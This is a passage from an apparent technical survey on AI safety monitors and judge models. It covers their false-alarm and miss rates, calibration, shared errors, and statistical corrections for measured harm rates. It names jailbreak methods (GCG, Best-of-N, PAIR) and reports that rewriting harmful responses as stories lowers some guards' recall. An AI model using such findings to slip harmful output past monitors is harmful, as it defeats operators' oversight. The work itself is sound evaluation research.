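The formula can also estimate how much early warning saves. For a loop that begins at token 10,000 and would run to a cap of 32,000, a repetition check that needs 500 more tokens and catches every such loop saves 67% of the tokens. A hidden-state monitor that reacts 1,600 tokens before the loop but catches only 74% of them saves 55%. Using both saves 72%. The early warning therefore adds five percentage points to the savings from a simple string comparison, but it raises false alarms on a quarter or more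 of normal traces. It is better suited to triggering a mild response, such as asking the model for its best answer so far.

The monitor must also save more computing power than it uses to check all the other outputs. If wasteful outputs use 5% of a service's computing power and the monitor saves 72% of that, it recovers 3.6% of the total. Under those conditions, a probe with an overhead below 0.5%, like the Sing Team's, could produce a net saving, but a judge that rereads every trace could not. False alarms reduce the saving further, because users will often resend a request that the monitor stopped after 2,000 tokens.

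### A monitor or a budget

A daily token budget limits how many tokens each user can consume. At $40 per million output tokens, a budget of 200,000 tokens limits the output cost to $8 per user per day. The budget needs no classifier, and users can't evade it by disguising wasteful output as legitimate work. A monitor doesn't set such a limit, because each wasteful output it misses can be as long as the system allows.

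A lower cap on response length gives similar certainty. Halving the maximum from 20,000 to 10,000 tokens saves half the tokens in every output that would have reached the old limit. A monitor that stops outputs after 2,000 tokens needs a recall of 56% on those outputs to save as much.

However, budgets and caps don't distinguish a mathematician with a hard problem from a user whose model is stuck, and someone with many accounts gets a separate budget for each. A budget also doesn't stop a customer who pays by the token from losing a day's allowance to a few loops. A repetition check takes little computing power and can end a loop after a few hundred wasted tokens while letting a productive reasoning trace of 30,000 tokens finish. Published detectors for needless work and for circular reasoning in varied words are either too unreliable or require too much computing power to replace a budget,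 though they could help decide when to prompt a model for its answer.

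## How often judge models are wrong, and why

Published error rates for judge and guard models that check for harmful content range from a few percent to nearly 50 percent. Much of that variation comes from which outputs the researchers chose to test the models on.

Reported error rates are lowest on ordinary test examples. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) ran four guard models on 100 human-labelled responses, half of them harmful. WildGuard missed 2% of the harmful responses and Llama Guard 3 missed 4%, and both flagged 12% of the safe ones. The classifier that comes with HarmBench, a public set of 400 harmful requests, missed 12% and flagged 22%. ShieldGemma missed half of the harmful responses. The test had only 50 harmful responses, so each miss counts for two percentage points.

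### Accuracy near chance on disputed outputs

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results. The team tested four open models: Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, a 27B Gemma model and Qwen3 32B. They gave each model 100 requests from HarmBench, both as plain requests and with four automated attack methods (GCG, GCG-REINFORCE, Best-of-N and PAIR). People rated 6,642 outputs from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers rated 2,370 of these outputs, and hired labellers rated the other 4,272. When the researchers checked 90 of the ratings, they agreed with 95% on whether the output was harmful.

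They compared these labels with the verdicts of Aegis-Guard, HarmBench's classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3. (The paper calls all four "judges", although they are fine-tuned for the task, as guard models are.) For the accuracy test, they kept equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs for each pairing of model and attack, which left 2,746 outputs. Overall accuracy ranged from roughly 51% to 59%, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy also varied with the model that wrote the output. On plain requests, HarmBench's classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's outputs and 58% of the larger Gemma's.

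A badly placed threshold could explain low accuracy, so the team also computed the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, called AUC in earlier sections). This is the chance that a judge scores a random harmful output above a random harmless one. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0.5 for one whose scores carry no information. No threshold would have made JailJudge a good judge of Llama 3.1 8B's outputs, because its AUROC on them ranged from 0.48 under GCG-REINFORCE, which uses a judge's score to guide its search, to 0.64 under GCG.

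### What the near-chance result covers

People labelled only outputs that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already scored as harmful, because most attack attempts end in a refusal or irrelevant text, and labelling those would have used up the budget. They rated 1,437 of the 6,642 outputs harmful and 5,205 harmless, so StrongREJECT was right about only 22% of what it flagged. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless outputs.) Heavy sampling helps to explain the low figure. Best-of-N made up to 10,000 attempts per request, and a false alarm rate of 0.1% across 10,000 harmless outputs produces about ten false alarms.

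The labelled set therefore consists mostly of outputs that one judge had already misclassified. Suppose a judge correctly classifies 99% of 900 obvious outputs and 55% of 100 disputed ones. Its accuracy is 94.6% on all 1,000 outputs but 55% on the disputed ones, which are the ones a study like this would label.

The filter also removed every harmful output that StrongREJECT had failed to flag. The tests can therefore measure how often a judge misses harm that StrongREJECT flagged, but they give little information about how often it misses harm in general, which matters most for a live monitor.

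When the classes are balanced, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, accuracy is the average of recall (the share of harmful outputs that the judge flags) and the share of harmless outputs that it passes. A judge that flags 90% of the harmful outputs and 75% of the harmless ones scores 57.5%, so a score near 50% can come from a judge that flags nearly everything rather than one that answers at random. That same judge would be right only 39% of the time on the original mix of labels, so balancing did not necessarily lower the judges' scores.

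All four judges date from 2024, and HarmBench's classifier is a fine-tuned Llama 2. The team did not test any large general model prompted as a judge. Some of the errors may also reflect different definitions of harm. The human raters counted partial answers full of caveats as harmful, along with instructions that would fail in practice. A judge that counts only usable help as harmful would mark both as safe without having misread anything.

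The result is good evidence about disputed outputs in research on attacks, where a judge decides which attempts succeeded, but it doesn't give an error rate for ordinary traffic. In the comparison by Waibl and colleagues described earlier, which left out borderline content, the best monitors caught 94% to 96% of harmful responses.

### The MLCommons evaluator

The more recent *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), from an organisation that develops shared AI benchmarks, measured how much more often eight open models produce unsafe responses under attack. Its evaluator, an ensemble of language models, passed 16.4% of hazardous responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. The researchers had tuned it to miss fewer hazardous responses at the expense of flagging more safe ones, and it had the best balance of the two errors among the candidates they tried. Its accuracy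 would be about 73% if calculated as in the balanced test above.

The evaluator first checks for a refusal and decodes any disguised text. It then scores the response from 0 to 2 on both legitimization (how far it treats the hazardous behaviour as acceptable) and enablement (how far it helps someone carry the behaviour out). For most hazards, a 2 on either scale makes the response a violation. Maple and colleagues measured the evaluator's error rates against 859 responses with human labels.

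The published error rate of 37.9% also seems to come from responses that were harder to judge than the benchmark's own. In the benchmark, the evaluator flagged 11.1% of responses to plain requests and 18.7% of responses to attacks. If it had flagged 37.9% of the safe responses there, and an even larger share of the hazardous ones, it would have flagged at least 37.9% of all responses.

Maple and colleagues advise against reading the unsafe-response rates as precise estimates, but they consider the evaluator stable enough for relative grades. They divide each system's rate by that of a fixed reference system judged by the same evaluator, so that errors common to all systems partly cancel. They acknowledge that errors may differ between systems, attacks and hazards, and division doesn't remove those differences. It also doesn't cancel false alarms, because they add to a rate instead of multiplying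 every rate by the same factor.

### Unfamiliar models and changes of style

One explanation for these errors is that guards are trained on responses from a few models and then used on responses from others. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guards on responses to attacks and grouped the results by the model that wrote the responses. One version of Aegis-Guard, trained on responses from a Mistral model, had an F1 score of 31 on Llama 2's responses and 89 on Zephyr's. WildGuard, trained on a more varied set, had scores that ranged only from 80 to 95.

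Unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation, though. Eight of the nine guards had their lowest F1 on Llama 2's responses, including the original Llama Guard, which was trained on responses from Llama models. Llama 2 may have given few harmful answers, and F1 tends to fall when harmful examples are rare.

Eiras and colleagues isolated the effect of style. They had a language model rewrite the responses in their test as bullet points, as formal news or as a story, and then asked for fresh human labels. The new labels agreed with the old ones in at least 99% of cases, so the rewriting had hardly changed what was harmful. The guards' verdicts changed more:

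| Guard model | Missed, original | Missed, news | Missed, story | False alarms, original | False alarms, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 24% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 52% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |

Presenting responses as bullet points made little difference. When the same responses were written as stories, three of the four guards missed more harmful ones but also raised fewer false alarms. The story form seems to have made these guards less likely to flag responses in general, much as a higher threshold would. Llama Guard 3 moved slightly in the other direction. A threshold set on ordinary answers could therefore behave differently when users ask for fiction.

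A guard model's verdict on a response can also depend too heavily on the request. Liu and colleagues replaced responses with a single space, which cannot be harmful, and asked three versions of Llama Guard to judge the response. The average probability of "safe" was about 63% after safe requests and between 16% and 29% after unsafe ones, so the guards were partly classifying the request. Reading the request and response together helps a monitor understand an ambiguous answer, as Anthropic found with its exchange classifiers, but it can also cause a false alarm when a model politely refuses a dangerous request.

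### Small changes to the judge's instructions

The way a prompted judge's instructions are written is another source of error. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote twelve versions of a judge prompt, all with the same definition of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used each version to grade six models' responses to HarmBench. It judged between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's responses harmful, depending on the version. Some versions differed in structure, such as whether the judge had to assess each claim separately, but differences in phrasing alone changed DeepSeek V3's rate by up to 20.1 percentage points.

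Most of this variation comes from copyright requests, which make up a quarter of HarmBench. The share of responses judged harmful varied by 39.6 points between prompts for copyright requests, and by no more than 5.4 points for any other category. Harassment did not vary at all, because the judge never found a harmful response there. Zhang's prompts define harm as specific, actionable information that enables harmful behaviour, and it is unclear how that applies to a paraphrase of a copyrighted text. A prompt's wording probably matters most when the definition doesn't settle whether a response is harmful.

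The ranking of the six models varied less between prompts than their rates did. DeepSeek ranked least safe and MiniMax M2 safest under nearly every prompt, while models in the middle often changed places. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment shows how much the results varied between prompts but not which prompt was most accurate.

### Scores that are too confident

Errors do less damage when the monitor's score reveals doubt, since an operator can send uncertain cases to a stronger checker. Liu and colleagues tested whether guards' scores allow this. They sorted verdicts into bins by confidence and computed the expected calibration error:

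ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b, N is the total number of verdicts, and the other two terms are the share of correct verdicts and the average confidence in that bin. Suppose a guard's verdicts fall into two bins. The first has 800 verdicts with an average confidence of 97%, of which about 80% are correct. The second has 200 verdicts with an average confidence of 70%, of which about 65% are correct. The guard's ECE is 0.8 × 17 + 0.2 × 5, or 14.6 percentage points.

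Across four sets of responses, nine guard models had average errors between 11.4% and 28.0%. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence. Many wrong verdicts therefore have confidence scores as high as those of right ones, and a rule that refers only low-confidence cases will miss them.

Temperature scaling is the usual way to correct miscalibrated confidence. It divides the model's raw scores by a constant T before turning them into probabilities. With T = 2, a confidence of 99% becomes about 91%. Liu and colleagues chose T on one dataset and applied it to the others, which lowered the average calibration error on responses for eight of the nine guard models, but only by 0.5 to 3.3 points. Scaling can bring confidence closer to actual accuracy, but with two labels it doesn't change the order of the outputs, so it can't raise recall at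 a given false alarm rate.

A guard with a different design can be better calibrated. ResponseGuard, which checks answers sentence by sentence, had a calibration error of 4.3%. When Na let the guard refer the least confident half of its cases elsewhere, its error rate on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%.

### Vague categories and inconsistent labels

Some apparent errors are disagreements about what a category covers. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to classify 392 HarmBench conversations under six definitions of each category, including those published by OpenAI, Meta and MLCommons. For hate speech, labels from any two sources differed on 3 to 20 conversations per thousand. For non-violent crime, labels differed between definitions on 209 to 587 per thousand. The model and the conversations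 were the same each time, so the differences came from the definitions. A guard trained on one company's definition of non-violent crime would look very inaccurate when tested on another's.

People given the same document also disagree. Berlin and Swanda, who work at Cisco, gave human annotators and three frontier models their own detailed definitions and counted how often three raters failed to agree on whether a conversation showed harmful intent:

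| Category | Three people, per 1,000 | Three models, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43 | 38 |
| Non-violent crime | 301 | 84 |
| Hate speech | 23 | 14 |

Berlin and Swanda examined the 91 cases where most of the human annotators disagreed with most of the models, and found two common human mistakes. Annotators filed a conversation under one category when it belonged in several, and they reacted to alarming language without working through the rules. The harassment document alone runs to more than 300 lines, which is too much for an annotator to keep in mind.

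At MLCommons, nine reviewers labelled the same 40 responses. Their agreement was high on the final verdict, at 0.88, but lower on the two scores that determine it, at 0.54 for legitimization and 0.63 for enablement. This gap is possible because different pairs of scores can lead to the same verdict. After that check, only one person labelled each remaining response, so one annotator's unusual reading of the rules could affect the measured error rates.

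### Written reasoning before the verdict

*GuardReasoner* (2025) reports a gain from having a judge explain its reasoning first. Its 1-billion-parameter guard, trained on examples with written reasoning, had an F1 score 6.3 points higher than a version trained on a mix of the original datasets without written reasoning.

Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, repeated the comparison under tighter control. Na trained the same Llama 3.2 model twice on GuardReasoner's training examples, once to write the reasoning and then the verdict, and once to give only the verdict. Over 13 test sets, the average F1 was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without, a difference well within the variation between training runs. Because Na changed only the training target, this is the better test of whether reasoning helps. GuardReasoner's gain may have come from other differences in the training data.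 Na also trained a separate classifier, LeanGuard, with 395 million parameters. It reached 82.90 with about a hundredth of the computation a reasoning guard uses.

The reasoning seems to have had little influence on the verdict. When Na had GuardReasoner rewrite its reasoning several times, the majority verdict differed from the original on about 5% of inputs. A probe on the model's activations gave "harmful" an average probability of 0.67 both early in the reasoning and at the verdict. Na repeated the resampling on a larger guard that handles images and text, and 2.5% of its verdicts on text changed. That guard scored slightly below ResponseGuard on responses but did better on prompts, mainly those with images.

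Reasoning may also make a guard harder to use at a strict threshold. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning improves overall accuracy but can lower recall when the operator allows very few false alarms. Na also found lower recall in a reasoning guard, which caught 10.1% of harmful examples at a false alarm rate of 1%, while LeanGuard caught 44.8%. The two guards also differ in architecture, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap. Reasoning probably lowers recall because a model that has just written an argument for a verdict assigns that verdict a probability close to 1. In the image and text guard, 99.8% of scores were practically 0 or 1, so an operator has almost no room to adjust the threshold.

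Na tested small reasoning guards, with up to 3 billion parameters, on a simple question about short texts. Na expects reasoning to help with policies that take several steps to apply. Reasoning did help most frontier judges find harmful actions in the long agent transcripts that Martin and Roger tested. Written explanations also have uses apart from accuracy, such as helping people find wrong labels in an existing dataset, as *GuardReasoner*'s did. An operator can generate explanations only for the cases that somebody will review.

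### Panels of judges

A panel of judges helps if its members make different mistakes. When three judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 90% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time. If each judge is right 55% of the time, their majority is right only 57% of the time, even if they err independently.

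In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the average of the judges' scores had no clear relationship with the human ratings. The judges also tended to be wrong about the same outputs. When every other judge was wrong about an output, the remaining judge's accuracy fell to as low as 17%, whereas a judge with independent errors would have stayed near its overall accuracy.

The team also tested whether agreement between judges is a sign that they are right. For each output they computed

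concordance = 1 − H(p)

where p is the share of judges that call the output harmful and H is the binary entropy, a measure of how evenly a vote is split. With four judges, a unanimous vote scores 1, a vote of three to one scores 0.19 and a tie scores 0. On several of the 100 requests, the judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong. Disagreement can still tell an operator which outputs need a closer look, but a unanimous verdict does not make a check unnecessary.

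Anthropic's combination of a probe and a text classifier did better than either alone, probably because the probe uses the model's activations and the classifier uses text. Adding another guard trained on similar data is less likely to help.

The team also proposes testing models only on requests that judges can handle. Keeping only the 41 requests with the highest judge accuracy raised the average to 70%. Some of that gain is automatic, because the team selected requests using the same accuracy scores it then reported. A benchmark built this way also leaves out the kinds of harm that are hardest to recognise.

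### Longer definitions

Berlin and Swanda's remedy is to write definitions that settle as many borderline cases as possible. They run several models on real conversations, trace each disagreement between the models to an unclear passage in the definition, and have a model draft a correction for a person to approve. Each definition covers one category and has separate labels for harmful intent and harmful content, so a request that the model refused can be labeled as having harmful intent but no harmful content.

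In a sample of real ChatGPT conversations, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about harassing content in 47.2 of every thousand when given a paragraph-length definition and in 1.5 when given the full document. The largest reduction in disagreement, by a factor of 57, was for GPT-5.4 Mini on harassing intent. On harassment, the smallest model, GPT-5.4 Nano, still disagreed with Opus several times as often as the larger models did. On questions of overall harm, Nano flagged content that Opus did not in 93% of their disagreements, often because it matched a keyword and ignored the exception that followed.

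However, agreement can rise without accuracy improving. The long documents contain many exclusions, such as fiction with no real target and hostility towards the AI itself. If these exclusions shrink the category, there is less to flag and so less to disagree about, whether or not the exclusions are wise. One series of revisions raised the harassment document's F1 from 0.47 to 0.65, which is a real improvement but still leaves many errors. Many of the remaining disagreements also depend on how suspicious a reader is of the user, which the rules do not specify.

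Berlin and Swanda use the policy documents mainly to produce reference labels for training and testing. A live monitor would be slow and expensive if it read hundreds of lines of policy for each category before every verdict, but a smaller guard model could learn from the labels.

### Human audit

People still have to check the judge's decisions, and what they can learn depends on which outputs they review. Reviewing only flagged outputs gives the judge's precision but not its recall, because reviewers never see the harmful outputs it missed. A purely random sample wastes most of their time on harmless outputs. If 2% of the outputs that a monitor passes are harmful, a random sample of 300 of them will contain about six harmful ones.

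As a compromise, an audit could use Berlin and Swanda's sampling method. For each category, they took 200 conversations that their production system had marked as suspicious and 1,000 that it had marked as clean, then weighted the results to match real traffic. The audit could add extra reviewers for cases where judges give different verdicts.

The sample should also include responses from the model that the monitor will watch. Maple and colleagues found that their human labels depended more on which model wrote the response than on who labeled it, and they plan to collect the next set from a wider range of models. The results of the guards that Liu and colleagues tested also varied clearly with the model that wrote the responses, so an error rate measured on one model's responses may not hold for its successor.

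## How judge errors distort detection rates and safety measurements

A monitor with very low error rates can still be wrong about most of what it flags, because harmful exchanges are rare in live traffic. Take 1,000,000 exchanges, 100 of them harmful, and a monitor with 95% recall and a false alarm rate of 0.05%. It catches 95 harmful exchanges and wrongly flags about 500 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so its precision is 95 / 595, or 16%. If π is the share of exchanges that are harmful, then

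precision = recall · π / (recall · π + false alarm rate · (1 − π))

Raising recall to 100% would hardly improve precision, which would still be only 17%. To reach 50% precision, the operator would have to cut false alarms to about one in 10,500 harmless exchanges.

Whether 16% precision is good enough depends on what a flag triggers. If the system blocks flagged responses, it withholds the answer in one of every 2,000 harmless exchanges, which many operators would accept. If people review the flags, they read about six exchanges for each harmful one they find, which is feasible for 595 cases. Suspending accounts on a single flag is much harder to defend. If every flag came from a different user, the operator would suspend five innocent users for each guilty one. A user with 1,000 harmless exchanges would also have a 39% chance of at least one false flag, assuming independent errors. Waiting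 for a second flag helps less than it would if errors were independent, because a biologist whose work triggers the monitor once will probably trigger it again.

*Bielik Guard* (2026) reports a test of several guard models on 3,000 random prompts from Polish users, in which annotators checked whatever each guard flagged. Bielik Guard flagged 2.83% of the prompts and the smallest Qwen3Guard flagged 19.37%. *Baszta* (2026), a paper on another Polish guard, gives their precision as 77.7% and 11.4% respectively. Each guard therefore flagged about 66 prompts correctly, but Bielik Guard flagged about 19 wrongly and Qwen3Guard about 515. These may not be the same 66 prompts, because the annotators applied each guard's own categories. The test gives no recall figures because the annotators reviewed only flagged prompts.

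Precision measured on a test set doesn't carry over to live traffic. In one of the test sets used in *Baszta*, 43.7% of the examples are harmful. A guard with 90% recall and a 17% false alarm rate would have a precision of 80% on that set, but 12% on traffic where 2.4% of prompts are harmful.

### From the reported rate to the true rate

A judge can substantially overestimate or underestimate how often a model produces harmful responses. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares four judges on the same 596 human-labelled responses. The paper's precision and recall figures imply that about 45% of the responses were harmful. HarmBench's classifier would have flagged 53%, and a small Qwen2.5 model prompted as a judge would have flagged 3%.

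The reported rate has two parts. The judge correctly flags a share of the harmful outputs (its sensitivity), and it wrongly flags a share of the safe ones (one minus its specificity). With a true rate of π,

reported rate = sensitivity · π + (1 − specificity) · (1 − π)

Solving for π gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

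π = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The MLCommons evaluator from the previous section has a sensitivity of 83.6% and a specificity of 62.1%. If it flags 45% of outputs, the true rate is (0.45 + 0.621 − 1) / (0.836 + 0.621 − 1) = 0.071 / 0.457, or about 15.5%. If it flags 37.9%, every flag is a false alarm and the true rate is zero.

| True rate of harm | Rate this judge reports |
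|---|---|
| 0% | 37.9% |
| 10% | 42.5% |
| 20% | 47.0% |
| 69.8% | 69.8% |
| 100% | 83.6% |

The judge overstates the rate of harm when the true rate is below 69.8% and understates it when the true rate is above that. It also makes changes in the rate look smaller than they are. If a developer halved the true rate from 20% to 10%, the reported rate would fall by less than a tenth.

Gaps this large occur in practice. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), a study of medical chatbots, the main judge called 44% of 120 responses unsafe, while most of the clinicians who reviewed them considered only 6.7% unsafe. The rates reported by a good judge need little correction. The DeepSeek-V3.2 judge in *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) wrongly flagged 6 of 258 safe responses and missed 3 of 366 harmful ones, according to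 one author's labels. With those error rates, a reported rate of 45% corresponds to a true rate of 44%.

The corrected estimate is negative when the reported rate is below one minus the specificity. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applies the correction to a judge that compares peer reviews, sets such estimates to zero. A slightly negative value can arise by chance, but a strongly negative one means that the error rates don't apply to the outputs. For example, the correction turns the 11.1% that the MLCommons evaluator reported for plain requests into −59%.

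The correction also fails if the judge never flags anything, because no formula can recover the number of defects from a reported rate of zero. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automated check failed none of 100 test conversations, though human review confirmed 23 defects in them. This happened mostly because the check ignored the judge's notes. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge had noted a suspected bug in 125, but the check failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule.

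*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction, which multiplies an attack's reported success rate by the judge's precision. In one comparison, this moved the Best-of-N attack from the highest success rate to the lowest. Multiplying by precision removes the false alarms but doesn't add back the harm the judge missed. An exact correction would also divide by the judge's recall. Precision also depends on how common harm is, so each attack and model needs its own precision figure.

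### An imperfect judge as the answer key

Judge errors do more damage when developers score a monitor against the judge's labels. Suppose 10% of 10,000 outputs are harmful, and the monitor has 95% recall and a 1% false alarm rate. Suppose also that the judge with 83.6% sensitivity and 62.1% specificity labels the outputs, and that its errors are independent of the monitor's.

| Output | Judge's label | Number | Flagged by the monitor |
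|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmful | 836 | 794 |
| Safe | Harmful | 3,411 | 34 |
| Harmful | Safe | 164 | 156 |
| Safe | Safe | 5,589 | 56 |

The judge labels 4,247 outputs harmful, and the monitor flags 828 of them. The monitor's measured recall is therefore 19.5%, although its true recall is 95%. Of the outputs the judge labels harmful, 3,411 are actually safe. The monitor correctly passes most of these, but each pass counts as a miss. Its measured false alarm rate is 3.7% instead of 1%, because 156 of its correct flags count as false alarms.

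If q is the judge's precision on these outputs, then

measured recall = q · recall + (1 − q) · false alarm rate

Here q is 836 / 4,247, or 19.7%. Even the DeepSeek judge, which has much lower error rates, would reduce the measured recall to 79% when 10% of outputs are harmful, and to 29% when 1% are. A good monitor can therefore have a low published recall if the judge is mediocre.

Human labels can cause the same problem. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an agent that correctly flagged a contract for lacking required tax clauses. A software bug had stored the annotator's objection as "no violation", so the judge, which followed the stored label, counted the flag as a false positive.

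If the judge's errors are independent of the monitor's, an operator can undo the distortion by applying the Rogan-Gladen correction to just the outputs the monitor flags. In the example, the monitor flags 1,040 outputs, and the judge labels 79.6% of them harmful. The correction raises that share to 91.3%, or 950 outputs, which is 95% of the 1,000 harmful ones.

### When judge and monitor share errors

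It is a poor assumption that two language models make independent errors. In the extreme case, a monitor that is a copy of the judge would miss 16.4% of harmful outputs and flag 37.9% of safe ones, yet scored against the judge's labels it would have a recall of 100% and a false alarm rate of zero. On the same test, the far better monitor in the table would have a measured recall of about 20%, so a developer who chose between them by these scores would pick the worse monitor.

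Developers often train monitors on labels from a judge or guard model and then test them on labels from the same source, so many monitors are partial copies of the model that grades them. Separately developed models share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company or family, because a judge marks wrong answers as correct when it would have given them itself. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), general models used as judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised scoring model from another vendor.

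Errors that the judge makes independently of the monitor lower the monitor's measured recall, and errors they share raise it, so a published recall can be wrong in either direction. The correction for the monitor's flags doesn't help with shared errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) notes that estimators that assume independent errors fail when models share errors. Using a judge from a different family may reduce the overlap, but only labels from another source, usually people, can show how much remains.

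### How many human labels a correction needs

A judge's sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates, from a calibration set that both people and the judge have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, a paper first released in November 2025, give a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. Leaving out small adjustments, the variance of the corrected rate is

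[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π)² · q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + π² · q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

where p is the reported rate among n test outputs, q₀ is the specificity, q₁ is the sensitivity, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of safe and harmful outputs in the calibration set. Running the judge on more outputs shrinks only the first term.

Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a specificity of 70% and a sensitivity of 90%, using 1,000 test outputs and 200 calibration labels. Over 10,000 runs at each of 21 true rates, the corrected 95% interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time. An interval around the raw rate almost never contained it, except at a few true rates where the judge's false positives and false negatives cancelled out. They also propose starting with about ten calibration examples of each class, then collecting more of whichever class adds more uncertainty. In the simulations, this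 gave shorter intervals than splitting the labels equally between the classes.

Correcting for judge errors isn't always worthwhile, because the people who label data for the correction could instead label a random sample of the test outputs and ignore the judge. Lee and colleagues derive the condition under which using the judge is better. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% even in the most favourable case, a true rate of 50%. By the same formula, both must exceed 99% at a true rate of 1%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, met the condition, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark.

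Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare the correction with methods that use the labels more efficiently. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) takes the judge's reported rate and subtracts the judge's average error on the human-labelled sample. A refinement, PPI++, starts from the human labels instead:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ · (judge's rate on the test outputs − judge's rate in the sample)

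Suppose people find harm in 15.5% of a random sample of 200 outputs. The judge flags 47% of that sample but 45% of the test outputs, so the sample probably has a slightly higher share of harmful outputs than the test set. With λ = 0.2, the method subtracts 0.2 times this 2-point difference, which lowers the estimate to 15.1%. The method sets λ to minimise the estimate's variance, so a poor judge gets little weight.

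The table applies the papers' variance formulas to the judge with 83.6% sensitivity and 62.1% specificity, using a true rate of 15.5%, 1,000 test outputs and 200 random human labels.

| Method | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen correction | ±16 points |
| PPI | ±7.7 points |
| Human labels alone | ±5.0 points |
| PPI++ | ±4.8 points |

With this judge, the Rogan-Gladen interval runs from about 0% to 31%, and a thousand verdicts add almost nothing to 200 human labels.

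Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, PPI++ has a smaller variance than PPI, which has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen. Maximum likelihood and an estimator based on the efficient influence function match PPI++ when labels are binary. In simulations with a judge that was right 60% of the time, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++. On Chatbot Arena votes, with human labels for 10% of the comparisons, 90% intervals averaged 76 to 96 points wide for Rogan-Gladen and 27 to 30 for the three best methods.

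When harm is rare, Rogan-Gladen has an advantage over PPI and PPI++, which need the human-labelled sample to have the same rate of harm as the test outputs. Lee and colleagues show that Rogan-Gladen stays unbiased when the rates differ, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on both sets. An operator can therefore calibrate on a set with many harmful examples.

### When error rates differ between systems

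That condition often fails when a study compares two systems. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns against measuring a judge's error rates on one model's outputs and reusing them for another's. If both models share the same error rates, the corrected difference between them is

(reported rate of A − reported rate of B) / J

where J, called Youden's J, is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. Part of the reported gap may exist only because the judge treats the two models differently, and dividing by J enlarges that part too.

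Fiedler tested this on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers (a J of 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's).

| Method | Gemma's lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
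| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made a wrong result much worse and still gave an interval that excluded zero. PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the lead. Fiedler recommends reporting each model's J and the difference between the two values as warning signs, but the shared correction can be wrong even when this check shows no problem. On mathematics questions, the difference in J could have been due to chance, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the two models were practically equal.

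The same thing can happen in a safety comparison with a good judge. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), Claude Sonnet 3.5 judged an agent's responses with and without access to its memory, and a person labelled 855 pairs. The judge wrongly flagged 4.5% of safe responses without memory and 16.5% with it. The published counts give these rates of unsafe responses:

| | Without memory | With memory | Difference |
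|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 9.7% | 20.7% | 11.0 points |
| Judge | 13.3% | 33.6% | 20.2 points |
| Judge, corrected with the error rates for no memory | 9.7% | 32.0% | 22.3 points |

Memory made the agent less safe, but the judge's errors nearly doubled the measured effect, and using the same correction with and without memory would have exaggerated it further. The judge's J was 0.91 without memory, so the distortion came from the change in its error rates when memory was added rather than from a weak judge.

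### What a published evaluation must state

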